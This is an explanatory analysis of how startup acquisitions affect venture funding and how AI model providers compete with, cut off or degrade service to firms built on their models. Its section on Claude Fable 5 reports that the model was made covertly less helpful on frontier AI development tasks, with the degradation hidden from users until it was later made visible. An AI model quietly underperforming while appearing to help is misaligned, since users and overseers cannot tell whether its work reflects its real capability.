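An acquisition can therefore encourage other founders if they expect the buyer to shelve what it bought, but it deters them if they expect the buyer to use it to compete with them. In the same model, the startup that will be bought has a stronger reason to enter, so total entry does not necessarily fall.

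The chance of selling their company can also change what founders try to make. They gain from selling because the merged company earns more than the two would as competitors, and they keep part of the difference. Teh and Wang point out that this difference isn't always larger for a more disruptive product.

In a made-up example, a dominant company and a startup would earn $100m if they merged, whichever product the startup makes. With a modest product, the startup would earn $10m on its own and the dominant company $80m, so a merger adds $10m. A bolder product costs $18m more to develop. With it, the startup would earn $30m and the dominant company $68m, so a merger adds only $2m. If the founders cannot sell, they do better with the bold product, which earns them $12m after the extra development cost, compared with $10m for the modest one. If they can sell and keep half of what the merger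 adds, they do better with the modest product, because they get $15m from it and only $13m from the bold one.

### What happened after real purchases

The best test would be how investors react when regulators block an acquisition by a large technology company, but Kamepalli and colleagues could not find such a case in the period they studied. They looked instead at completed acquisitions, assuming that each one leads investors to expect that regulators will allow more like it.

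Between 2006 and 2018, Google and Facebook bought nine software companies for more than $500m each, including YouTube for $1.65bn and WhatsApp for $19bn. For each purchase, Kamepalli and colleagues identified startups with similar business descriptions and calculated their early-stage funding as a share of all venture investment in software. In the three years after a purchase, this share fell by more than 40%, and the startups' share of deals fell by more than 20%. Investment also fell after large software purchases by other companies, but only about a third as much.

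In its summary, Chicago Booth, the business school where Rajan and Zingales work, reports instead that investment grew by more than 40% after those other purchases. Both accounts can be true, because investment near those companies had been falling before the purchase and recovered afterwards. It could therefore be higher than in the year of the purchase and still lower than the average for earlier years.

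Investment in startups similar to the nine companies that Google and Facebook bought was already falling before the purchases, so some of the 40% drop afterward might have happened anyway. However, the number of deals fell faster after the purchases than before.

Startups similar to the nine targets might also have lost funding because they were founded in the hope of a sale to Google or Facebook, and the buyer chose another company. Kamepalli and colleagues tested this by looking at startups that were only 75% to 85% similar to the target, and found much the same drop. But their main sample included all startups more than 80% similar, so the two groups overlap.

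*Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups* (Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, 2026) examines 742 product markets from 2003 to 2021, some as narrow as casual games or fantasy sports. It compares markets in which Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM or Microsoft had bought a startup with similar markets in which none of them had. In the five years after the first purchase, the difference in entry rates between the two groups declined by more than 20% in both the United States and the European Union. The difference in venture funding declined by 56% in the EU.

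These effects took years to appear. In the EU, entry and funding were significantly lower than in the comparison markets only from the sixth year. The American markets initially had more new firms and more funding than the comparison markets, and their funding became significantly lower only from the fifth year. The American pattern could reflect deterrence, but it could also arise if large technology companies buy into fashionable markets that later cool down.

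Koski and colleagues reply that the two groups were moving in parallel before the purchases, but their own estimates leave some doubt. In their ten-year American sample, the funding gap had already shrunk from 2.05 to 1.44 on a logarithmic scale between the third and the second year before the purchase, though with wide margins of error. The scale is also a problem because zero has no logarithm, so they replaced zero funding with the equivalent of $1,000. A market that goes from no funding to $1m then counts as having grown a thousandfold, and tiny markets can have a large influence on the percentages.

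Other researchers have found that acquisitions attract investors. Prado (2021), in *Kill Zones*, analysed almost 400 acquisitions by Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft between 2010 and 2020. Funding for American startups in the same industry segment was 30.7% higher on average over the following year. For European startups, it rose by 32.1% in the first quarter. The increases lasted only a few months. A later version by Prado and Johannes Bauer found no negative effect on funding in ten years of data, according to ITIF's summary, *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023).

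Jin and colleagues found a much larger increase. They took 2,023 American startups that companies of all kinds had bought between 2014 and 2016, and matched them with similar startups that had stayed independent. Venture investment in the area around the purchased startups roughly tripled relative to the area around the others. They think investors take a purchase as a sign that a market is promising. The effect was stronger where few startups had received funding before, which fits this explanation.

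The paper found no significant difference between the five giants and other buyers. But it also reports that the giants made only 1.42% of technology acquisitions between 2010 and 2020. At that rate, they would have made about 29 of the 2,023 purchases, a small sample for ruling out a difference. Jin once worked at Amazon, and both Jin and Wagman have consulted for companies that the paper covers.

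### A funding penalty without a purchase

*Tech Giants and New Entry Threats* distinguishes the risk to a startup of being close to a giant from any risk added by the giant's acquisitions. Investors' complaints tend to combine the two. The paper classifies a startup as close if its business description is unusually similar to the product descriptions in a giant's annual report. It compares these startups with those close to five other large technology companies, including Adobe and Oracle.

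From 2012 to 2015, startups close to the giants became 7 percentage points less likely to get a second round of funding than in earlier years. Startups close to the other large companies became 5.7 points more likely to get one, a difference of nearly 13 points. Those close to the giants were also more likely to shut down. The penalty was gone from 2016 to 2018, possibly because public scrutiny had made the giants more careful.

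The paper reports that the penalty fell mainly on startups without patents, but this is uncertain because the estimated penalty for startups with patents was only slightly smaller. That test included only 437 startups, compared with 1,502 in the test of startups without patents, so it may have had too few to detect the penalty.

Acquisitions made little difference to how many new startups entered the giants' markets. More acquisitions by the giants were associated with fewer new startups in only one of four estimates for 2013 to 2015, compared with three of four for the five other companies. The giants also attracted more new startups than the average technology company, perhaps because the possible rewards made up for the lower chance of success.

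Investors seem to care about the power of established companies. When the US Department of Justice's antitrust division closed some of its field offices in 2013, venture capitalists invested less in startups in the affected areas, according to *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023). The decline came mainly from concentrated industries and was not significant in competitive ones. Weaker enforcement might allow harmful acquisitions, but also many other kinds of unfair treatment.

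### Where the disagreement comes from

Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, also studied several hundred purchases by the five giants Prado examined, and found a clear negative effect on investment. The number of purchases therefore can't fully explain the conflict.

| Study | Purchases | Comparison | Venture funding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
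| Kamepalli and colleagues | 9 large ones by Google and Facebook | Earlier years and other software purchases | Share of software funding down over 40% in three years |
| Koski and colleagues | The first in each market by any of six giants | Similar markets without a purchase | Difference down 56% in the EU in five years |
| Gugler and colleagues | Several hundred by five giants | Control groups | Down, but less so over time |
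| Prado | Almost 400 by five giants | Other segments and periods | Up 30.7% in the US over a year, then fading |
| Jin and colleagues | 2,023 by buyers of all kinds | Areas around startups that stayed independent | Roughly tripled |

The findings conflict partly because the studies looked at different lengths of time after an acquisition. Prado found a rise that faded within months, while Koski and colleagues found declines that built up over several years. Both could be right if an acquisition first draws attention to a market, and investors later decide that the acquirer will be hard to beat or that the best chance of a sale has passed.

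The period studied also matters. The giants' purchases reduced venture capital and patent applications until about 2010, according to *Florian Szücs*, a profile from WU, the Vienna university where Szücs works. The profile doesn't explain why Prado's data, which begin in 2010, show a rise. Gugler and colleagues think the effects improved because the giants' products and technologies became more alike, which increased competition among them. But *Tech Giants and New Entry Threats* finds a funding penalty that appeared only in 2012, which doesn't fit neatly with this explanation.

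The results can also depend on how broadly a study defines a market. Prado divided the whole technology industry into just over 170 segments, so a direct competitor of Google and an add-on for Google's products might be in the same one. If they were, moving investment from the competitor to the add-on would not change the segment's total. Kamepalli and colleagues used groups of similar startups, which are more likely to show such a move, but some contain only a handful of firms.

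The size of an acquisition probably matters too. Kamepalli and colleagues chose purchases above $500m because these are the most informative about what regulators will allow. Most of the giants' purchases are much smaller. Teh and Wang cite a count of 362 purchases by the five giants between 2018 and 2023, and half of the startups bought were no more than five years old. A small purchase made to hire a few engineers is unlikely to convince founders or investors that a market is closed to new firms.

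None of these studies can fully solve the problem that companies choose what to buy. Acquisitions will seem to attract investment if companies buy into markets that are about to grow, and to drive it away if they buy when investor interest is at its peak.

The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that technology acquisitions in general deter investors. Funding plausibly falls after large purchases by dominant platforms, but researchers have not shown that the purchases cause the fall. Even if they do, a ban could leave fewer startups. Jin and colleagues report an estimate by the economist Luise Eisfeld that banning acquisitions of startups would reduce entry into the business software market by 8% to 20%. According to Koski and colleagues, Eisfeld also found that the prospect of being acquired makes new firms less diverse. This fits the theory that buyers influence what founders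 make as well as how many people found firms.

### The price of an application firm

Application firms often lack the network effects that Kamepalli and colleagues' mechanism depends on. Contract-drafting software is about as useful to a law firm whether or not other law firms have it. A lawyer might put off buying the software because they expect a model provider to absorb it soon, but the delay would not make it less useful to other customers.

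The bargaining problem does apply to AI providers. In the hypothetical $100m venture, a copy left the founder with only 20% of the value. If a provider can credibly threaten to make that copy, the founder is better off accepting any offer above $20m than carrying on alone. A sale therefore offers little protection against copying, because the threat of it lowers the price the provider has to offer.

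A second provider could push the price back up by bidding for the same firm, especially if each fears what the other would do with it. But if AI lets every bidder build its own version of the product for $1m, none of them has much reason to pay more than that for the software, and the founder would get a higher price only if they also wanted the firm's customers, data or staff.

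## Have AI model providers competed against the firms built on their models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell applications that compete with those of their customers. Anthropic has also cut several companies off from its models, and OpenAI told one company it would do the same but then reversed the decision. According to an estimate in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), these three providers controlled almost 90% of the $37bn market for selling AI to businesses at the end of 2025. An application firm that loses access to one of them therefore has few comparable suppliers left.

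### Rival products

Coding tools, which write and edit software on request, are the clearest case. When Anthropic launched its own coding application, Claude Code, in February 2025, many programmers were already using its Claude models through Cursor, a coding tool that Semafor describes as one of Anthropic's biggest customers. Cursor was then competing for programmers with a company it paid for models. OpenAI, another of Cursor's suppliers, has a coding application called Codex, and Google has Gemini Code Assist.

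Cursor survived the competition. Brookings cites an estimate from early 2026 that Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares. By June, Claude Code had passed both in revenue, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, which draws on reporting by The Information. Because the market is growing fast, Cursor could lose share and still sell more each year.

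In February 2026 Anthropic moved into law and finance with plugins for Claude Cowork, its general tool for office work. The plugins automate routine work on documents, so they compete with firms such as Harvey, a legal startup. Brookings expects most law firms to keep paying an outside company to check software they rely on for important work. Harvey's president has since said that its platform processes 14 times as much text as it did six months earlier. Harvey therefore doesn't appear to be losing its customers, although the amount of text processed doesn't measure revenue or profit.

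In 2026, a few weeks before launching a tool called Claude Design, Anthropic asked the design software company Figma and its competitor Canva to take part as partners. Just before the release, Anthropic added so many features that Claude Design competed directly with both of them, The Decoder reports. Figma pulled out, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". The case is worrying for founders because Figma had so little warning even as a partner.

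### Cutting off access

In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) use the case of Windsurf, another coding tool, to argue for a neutrality rule, which would require providers to offer similar terms to similar customers and to their own products. Windsurf began in 2021 with software for computer chips, switched to coding in 2022, and was earning $100m a year by April 2025. OpenAI then began talks to buy it for $3bn, and in early May the press reported a deal.

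About a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to the Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days. Some frustrated Windsurf users switched to other tools. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

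Both explanations can be true. A provider short of computing power has to turn some customers away, and one about to join a rival is an obvious choice. But Anthropic had launched Claude Code only a few months earlier, so it also stood to gain if Windsurf became less attractive. Outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced its decision.

OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. Google paid $2.4bn to hire Windsurf's leaders and license its technology, and Cognition, the maker of a competing tool, bought the rest. The cut-off damaged Windsurf, but by late 2025 it was offering more than 20 models, again including Anthropic's, and its default model was based on Claude.

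In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to TechRound, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of using Claude's coding tools while preparing to launch GPT-5, in breach of its ban on using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI described its use as evaluation and said this was standard practice in the industry. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor. Brookings reports that xAI had been using Claude to help train and test one of its own models.

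Anthropic based the action against OpenAI on its own commercial terms. Under those terms, as Brookings quoted them in March 2026, customers may not use Anthropic's services "to build a competing product or service" unless Anthropic expressly approves. The equivalent rules at Google and OpenAI covered only competing models. A startup that used Claude to build a rival to Claude Code could therefore well break Anthropic's rule, while one that used OpenAI's models to build a rival to Codex would not obviously break OpenAI's.

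Anthropic's wording also means that a firm can become a competitor without changing what it does. A startup that built a legal application on Claude in 2025 was not competing with any specialised legal product from Anthropic, but it arguably was after Anthropic launched the plugins in February 2026. Anthropic has tolerated many such firms, including Cursor, but they depend on it continuing to do so. The restriction does not stop Anthropic from competing with them.

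### A weaker model for some tasks

A provider can also keep a customer but give it worse help. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) reproduces the passage of the card that caused an outcry. In it, Anthropic said it had made Fable 5 less effective at tasks involved in developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips.

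Anthropic planned to hide the safeguard on AI development from users, although they could see when safeguards were applied to some other restricted tasks, such as some in biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its help worse by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal calculations or giving it extra training. Anthropic argued that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that the safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms.

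EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* gives Anthropic's estimate that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This didn't reassure Ready, who had trained a small model to sort search results for a travel app. Many ordinary software companies now train models like this, and Anthropic had not clearly distinguished their work from frontier research. If Claude gave bad advice, a developer could not know whether the cause was a hard problem, a model error or the safeguard.

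*Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic meant its restriction to keep out Chinese AI companies, but that Western researchers objected most fiercely. Anthropic kept the restriction, but within days it apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, while warning that more users might now trigger the safeguards by mistake.

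The change matters a good deal to application firms because a developer who sees a restriction can switch to another model right away, while one who doesn't know about it might spend weeks on a problem that another model would have solved.

Some developers suspect a commercial motive and fear that Anthropic will extend such limits to basic features of AI applications, according to The Decoder. The investor Martin Casado, who has a stake in the argument because he sits on Cursor's board, predicted in April 2026 that the companies that make the most powerful models would soon be the only ones with access to them, and everyone else would get smaller versions. The Fable 5 case shows that a provider can degrade its model for chosen tasks without customers noticing, but it does not show that Anthropic has done this to protect one of its own applications.

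### Buying application firms

Providers also enter markets by buying firms already in them. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe a "spree" of purchases by OpenAI in coding, personal finance and health technology. OpenAI also invests in its customers. Its startup fund led an $8m investment in the maker of Cursor in October 2023, and it has backed Harvey too. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that this gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal startups, though they do not say that it has done so.

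SpaceX, a newer provider, made the largest purchase. It merged with xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. In April it obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60bn or pay $10bn for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). It completed the purchase on 14 August. Cursor had started by renting other companies' models. Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's computing power would let it train stronger models of its own that cost less to run.

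Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It accuses Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and says Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

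Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said the company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", tbreak reports. OpenAI had been supplying Cursor for nearly four years.

The cut-off never took effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The tool keeps OpenAI's models and gains the company's newer Astra models, while SpaceX accepts stronger protections on how it uses the models and what they produce. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) also describes the deal as a reversal. For three months, though, Cursor had to tell its customers it might lose one of its main suppliers.

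Anthropic kept supplying Cursor throughout, even though Cursor now belonged to a rival. IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggests that the value of SpaceX's computing power may have influenced Anthropic. Park, writing for Forkast, reports that Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX for roughly $1.25bn a month.

### Who has lost access

| Date | Restriction | Provider's reason | Link to a rival model provider |
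|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic withdraws Claude models from Windsurf | Scarce capacity, and reluctance to supply OpenAI | OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf |
| August 2025 | Anthropic cuts off OpenAI | Breach of its terms | OpenAI is one |
| January 2026 | Anthropic blocks xAI's use of Claude through Cursor | Use of Claude in developing a rival model | xAI is one |
| June 2026 | Anthropic weakens Fable 5 for AI development | Rivals that break its terms | None needed, as it depends on the task |
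| August 2026 | OpenAI gives notice to Cursor, later reversed | Doubts that SpaceX would keep to its terms | SpaceX had bought Cursor |

In all four cases where a provider cut off a company or gave notice that it would, the company was a rival model provider or had become linked to one. None was an independent application firm that lost access simply because its product was too successful. Anthropic kept selling to Cursor for well over a year while Cursor competed with Claude Code.

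This should reassure founders somewhat, but a firm can still lose access to models when its founders try to sell it. Windsurf lost its supply over just a rumour of a sale. Many founders hope to sell their company, and the providers are among the most likely buyers. If a sale to one provider can cut the firm off from another's models, the firm is worth less to every provider that might bid for it.

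Fear of being copied also explains more of the providers' behaviour than a wish to crush startups does. A company can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, so a provider has good reason to worry when a customer passes those answers to a rival. But this concern is hard to separate from ordinary competitive motives. OpenAI said it was concerned that SpaceX would misuse its models, but ending the contract would also have weakened a competitor to Codex.

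### What providers learn from their customers

Many customers of AI companies worry about what happens to the code, contracts and plans they send them. Semafor describes a related fear about the engineers AI companies send to help customers install their models, who return knowing a great deal about how a bank or a retailer works. Will Wilson, who runs the software company Antithesis, said that customers have to send "all of their IP" to somebody who might be trying to replace them, though he added that he himself was not scared of Anthropic.

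The AI companies say they will not take their customers' business in this way, and Semafor refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for business customers. Asked why customers should trust Anthropic, Syed Mohiuddin, its head of healthcare, called it "a fair question" because the company makes both models and applications. He pointed out that Claude Code had not put the coding tools Cursor or Replit out of business. That is true so far, but it is weaker than a promise to stay out of customers' markets.

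None of the cases above includes evidence that a provider used a customer's private data to copy its product. Figma's complaint, reported by The Decoder, is about candour rather than stolen information. Even the providers' critics describe such copying only as a possibility. Ramzanali and Rajan list copycat products built with customers' data among the problems that could emerge, based on what has happened in other markets. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to forbid the practice but give no example of it.

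There is no known case of a provider using customers' private data to decide what to build, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since customers can't see how a provider's product teams make that choice. Providers also may not need such data. Anthropic knew that programmers liked using Claude to write code, and the press had reported how quickly Cursor and Windsurf were growing.

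A provider can also learn from its own invoices, which show how much each application firm is buying. A sharp rise suggests that the firm's product is selling well. In Madsen and Vellodi's model of copying, a platform needs only sales figures to identify successful products. A promise not to look at customers' documents would not stop a provider from using its billing records.

The most obvious way for a provider to get an application firm's data is to buy the firm. Semafor expected Cursor's "vast swaths of data" to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models many Cursor users had been using.

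### When a better model replaces the product

An application firm can lose customers to its model provider when the provider improves the model, even if the provider neither copies the firm's product nor restricts its access to the model. Suppose lawyers use an application that finds 90 of every 100 errors in their contracts, while the same model in an ordinary chatbot finds 60. If a lawyer values each additional error found at $5, the application is worth up to $150 more than the chatbot. Then the provider releases a better model, which finds 90 errors in the chatbot and 96 in the application. Although the application has improved, its advantage has shrunk from 30 errors to 6, so the lawyer will now pay at most $30 extra for it.

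A new model release can damage applications that handle contracts even if nobody at the provider was thinking about contracts. The same release might do as much damage to applications for tax advice, translation and customer service. Amazon and Apple, by contrast, had to choose each market they entered.

*Generative AI Platforms as Institutional Catalysts of Digital Entrepreneurship*, a case study of OpenAI and the businesses around it from 2020 to 2025, explains that application firms depend on a model for what their product can do, while Amazon sellers and app store developers depend on the platform mainly to reach customers. A new version of the model may improve a firm's product or make it worse. When a provider retires an old version, a whole group of features can stop working, and a price rise can make a profitable product lose money.

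Switching to another provider's model doesn't recover the $120 that the contract application lost, because every provider's next model will probably be better at finding errors, and the lawyer can use any of them directly.

This kind of absorption is hard to separate from deliberate competition in practice. Providers choose which skills to train, and have put great effort into coding because programmers pay well for it. Once a model is good at a task, turning that skill into a product may take little extra work. Anthropic entered law and finance with additions to a tool it already sold, so the better model probably did much of what would once have required a new application.

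Better models also make new products possible. Cursor says it went from completing the next few lines of a programmer's code to building AI "teammates" that can take on real work, and that better models have steadily expanded what people can build. To benefit, it had to keep replacing its own product. A competitor still selling only line completion in 2026 would have been charging for something a programmer could get from almost any chatbot.

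## When does it pay a model provider to disadvantage firms that depend on it?

Anthropic kept selling Claude to Cursor after launching Claude Code, a rival product. If it had given Cursor slower or weaker service, some programmers might have moved to Claude Code, but Cursor might have bought from OpenAI instead. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier denies or degrades an input that its rivals in another market need. Foreclosure pays if the supplier gains more from customers who leave its rivals than it loses in sales to those rivals.

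### Weighing users against access fees

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to several rival firms and also runs its own application. The provider first sets an access fee and the quality of service each application gets, which covers speed, reliability, features and how much text the model can take in at once. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. All the firms then choose how much work to put into their products and what to charge, and users pick an application.

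The provider serves its own application better than its rivals' if

α · m · s_U · (1 − s_U + s) > p · ρ · η / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the provider's service, not the firm's own work | 0.6 |
| m | Provider's margin on each user of its own application | 2 |
| s_U | Share of users who choose the provider's application | 0.3 |
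| s | Share of users who choose each rival | 0.1 |
| p | Access fee that each rival pays | 0.5 |
| ρ | Chance that a rival is in the market | 0.8 |
| η | Percentage fall in that chance when service gets 1% worse | 0.5 |
| q | Quality of the service that rivals get, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |

The left side is what the provider gains from users when it widens the gap in service slightly, and the right side is the access revenue it loses as rivals leave. With these values the gain is 0.6 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.288 and the loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.25, so discrimination pays. Now suppose that rivals can easily switch to another supplier, which doubles η to 1. The loss rises to 0.5, and discrimination no longer pays. (This holds the market shares and the quality of service fixed. In the full model they would change too.)

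Most of the gain, 0.252 of the 0.288, comes from serving the provider's own application better, and 0.036 comes from serving rivals worse. If the cost of good service makes 0.80 the provider's best choice for its rivals, its own application gets about 0.94. A provider with no application of its own would give those firms about 0.86. Founders in this example therefore get slightly worse service and also face a competitor with much better service.

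The example is close to the point where disadvantaging dependent firms stops being profitable. Under Besanson's pricing rule, an application with 30% of users would earn a margin of about 1.43 rather than 2, which cuts the gain to 0.21, less than the loss. For a given margin, the gain is largest when the provider's application has about half of all users. Better service benefits little business when the application has very few users, and few are left to win when it has nearly all of them.

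### Waiting until rivals are locked in

A provider may treat application firms well until they have built their products around its model. Besanson shows that the provider can then worsen the service until a firm is barely better off staying than leaving.

Suppose a startup earns $10m a year with good service from its model provider. It could earn $9m with another supplier, but switching would cost $3m. In the second year, the provider can let the startup's profit fall to $6m before switching becomes worthwhile. The startup then earns $16m over the two years instead of $20m. A founder who expected this would not spend $18m on building the product, even though good service in both years would have made it worth building.

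Besanson also considers a provider that keeps its strongest model for itself and a few partners. If the ordinary model fixes 60 of 100 software bugs and the restricted one fixes 80, the gap between them is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%. The provider gains more from foreclosure when this gap is larger and when it excludes a larger share of customers.

The paper's real-world example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at cybersecurity, which Anthropic gave to about 12 partners in April 2026. Besanson puts the gap in cybersecurity at 25% to 40% and the share of paying customers excluded at about 95%. But the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic published its reasons and committed to a wider release once it had safeguards. Besanson therefore treats the restriction as a plausible safety measure, although the arrangement could also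 serve a commercial purpose.

According to Besanson, competition among ordinary models does not erode the advantage of a restricted one. That seems right as long as no other provider has an equally strong model. If one does and sells it openly, the excluded firms can buy it from that provider.

### What the model leaves out

Because the model has only one provider, η has to stand for several reactions. A rival may close down, move to another supplier or send part of its work elsewhere. All three cost the provider revenue and so discourage it from degrading the service. A high η protects founders if it reflects their ability to switch, but if it reflects bankruptcies, the provider holds back only because it would destroy its own customers.

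The model also probably overstates the gain from taking a rival's users. It assumes that each rival pays a fixed fee, whereas providers usually charge by use. Suppose a provider makes a profit of $12 a month from each person who uses a rival's coding tool, and $20 from each user of its own. A user who switches to the provider's tool adds only $8 to its monthly profit.

Besanson applies the formula to real companies and reports a service gap of about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Besanson chose several of the inputs by judgment, and so presents the figures as a comparison of risks, not as estimates. Even the comparison is doubtful, because the formula gives a gap of at most about 0.05 for Google with the values listed in the paper.

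Nobody had systematically measured these gaps by April 2026, and Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code. Researchers could test for them by sending identical requests through a provider's own product and through the access it sells to other firms, over several months, and comparing speed, errors and limits. Even then, the provider's product may do better because of its search tools or instructions rather than favourable service.

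### A few providers take most of the money

Application firms can threaten to leave a model provider only if they have an alternative. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) how businesses divide their spending on access to language models. The report drew on a September survey of almost 400 American decision-makers, and its estimates appear in a Chinese news article, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

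| Provider | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. On these figures, the score rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100, which is like going from three and a half equal firms to two and a half.

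Use of AI models is spread more evenly across model developers than spending is. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to more than 400 models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, concentration among model developers rose from 1,996 to 3,436 measured in dollars, but fell from 1,509 to 1,117 measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and probably attracts developers who like to try different models, so the wider market may be less varied.

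*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (March 2026) reports that concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years and that token prices fell roughly 600-fold. It came out too early to cover most of the year in which Menlo Ventures found Anthropic pulling ahead.

The market is concentrated, but its leader can change quickly, so a provider that mistreats its customers gives competitors an easy opportunity to win them over. Besanson puts Anthropic's share of business use at only about 12% in 2023. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic overtaking one another within months, and reports that companies were avoiding long commitments so that they could switch. Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic again in spending by more than 70,000 American companies. The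 Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that OpenAI has also offered more flexible discounts, while Anthropic has taken a hard line.

Competition between providers helps application firms less when the providers also lead the application market. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies now share 70% of business spending on AI coding tools. The leader has more than half of the market, which is about where the gain in Besanson's formula peaks. A coding startup that leaves one of the big providers may well have to buy from another provider that competes with it.

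### How hard it is to switch

A firm can sometimes send requests to a different model with only a small change to its software, especially if it already uses a routing program, but getting equally good results is harder. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, says a firm may have to redo connections to other software, access permissions, stored instructions, and tests designed around one model's behaviour. Firms sometimes avoid even a newer version of the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests that a firm may keep using a version that has passed its tests after stronger ones appear.

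Borri and colleagues found that only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026, slightly fewer than at the start of 2025. This is surprisingly low for a marketplace built to make switching easy. Many of the rest are probably small projects that have never needed a second model, so the figure doesn't prove that they are locked in. But an application that has never run on another model will take longer to move in an emergency.

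Big savings can justify the trouble of switching models. Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

Switching providers may become harder as firms use providers' tools for building agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. An agent platform can hold instructions, connections and records of work in progress, so a firm that leaves may have to move these as well as redirect its requests. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this lock-in can grow even while token prices fall. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes an August survey in which 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent tools built mainly on them, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. The samples are small, but they suggest that many firms buy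 Anthropic's models without committing to its platform.

### Open-weight models as a way out

An application firm can run an open-weight model itself or rent it from any company that hosts it, so no provider can cut the firm off. Having this option helps even firms that never use an open-weight model. In the lock-in example, the provider could push the startup's profit down to $6m, because the startup could earn $9m elsewhere but would have to spend $3m to switch. If a good open-weight model raised what the startup could earn elsewhere to $9.5m and cut the switching cost to $1m, the provider could not push its profit below $8.5m.

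Open-weight models cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens, compared with 70 cents for closed models, according to Menlo Ventures figures reported by 岳. Open-weight models' share of the tokens that American businesses use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The change was much faster on OpenRouter. Taboga estimates that the closed models of four leading American companies fell from 62% of tokens there in January 2026 to 23% in July, even though use of those models almost tripled.

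*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argued in March that open-weight models had already turned closed ones into a commodity with no lasting advantage. The later spending figures don't fit that claim. Businesses would be unlikely to pay five times as much per token, or give three providers 95% of their spending on access, if they thought the models were interchangeable.

Customers pay partly for the service around the model. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its scores were close to those of the best American models, and running a standard set of tests on it cost 57% less than on Claude Fable 5. Within days, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. Taboga notes that banks and hospitals also want a supplier that will accept legal responsibility, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one.

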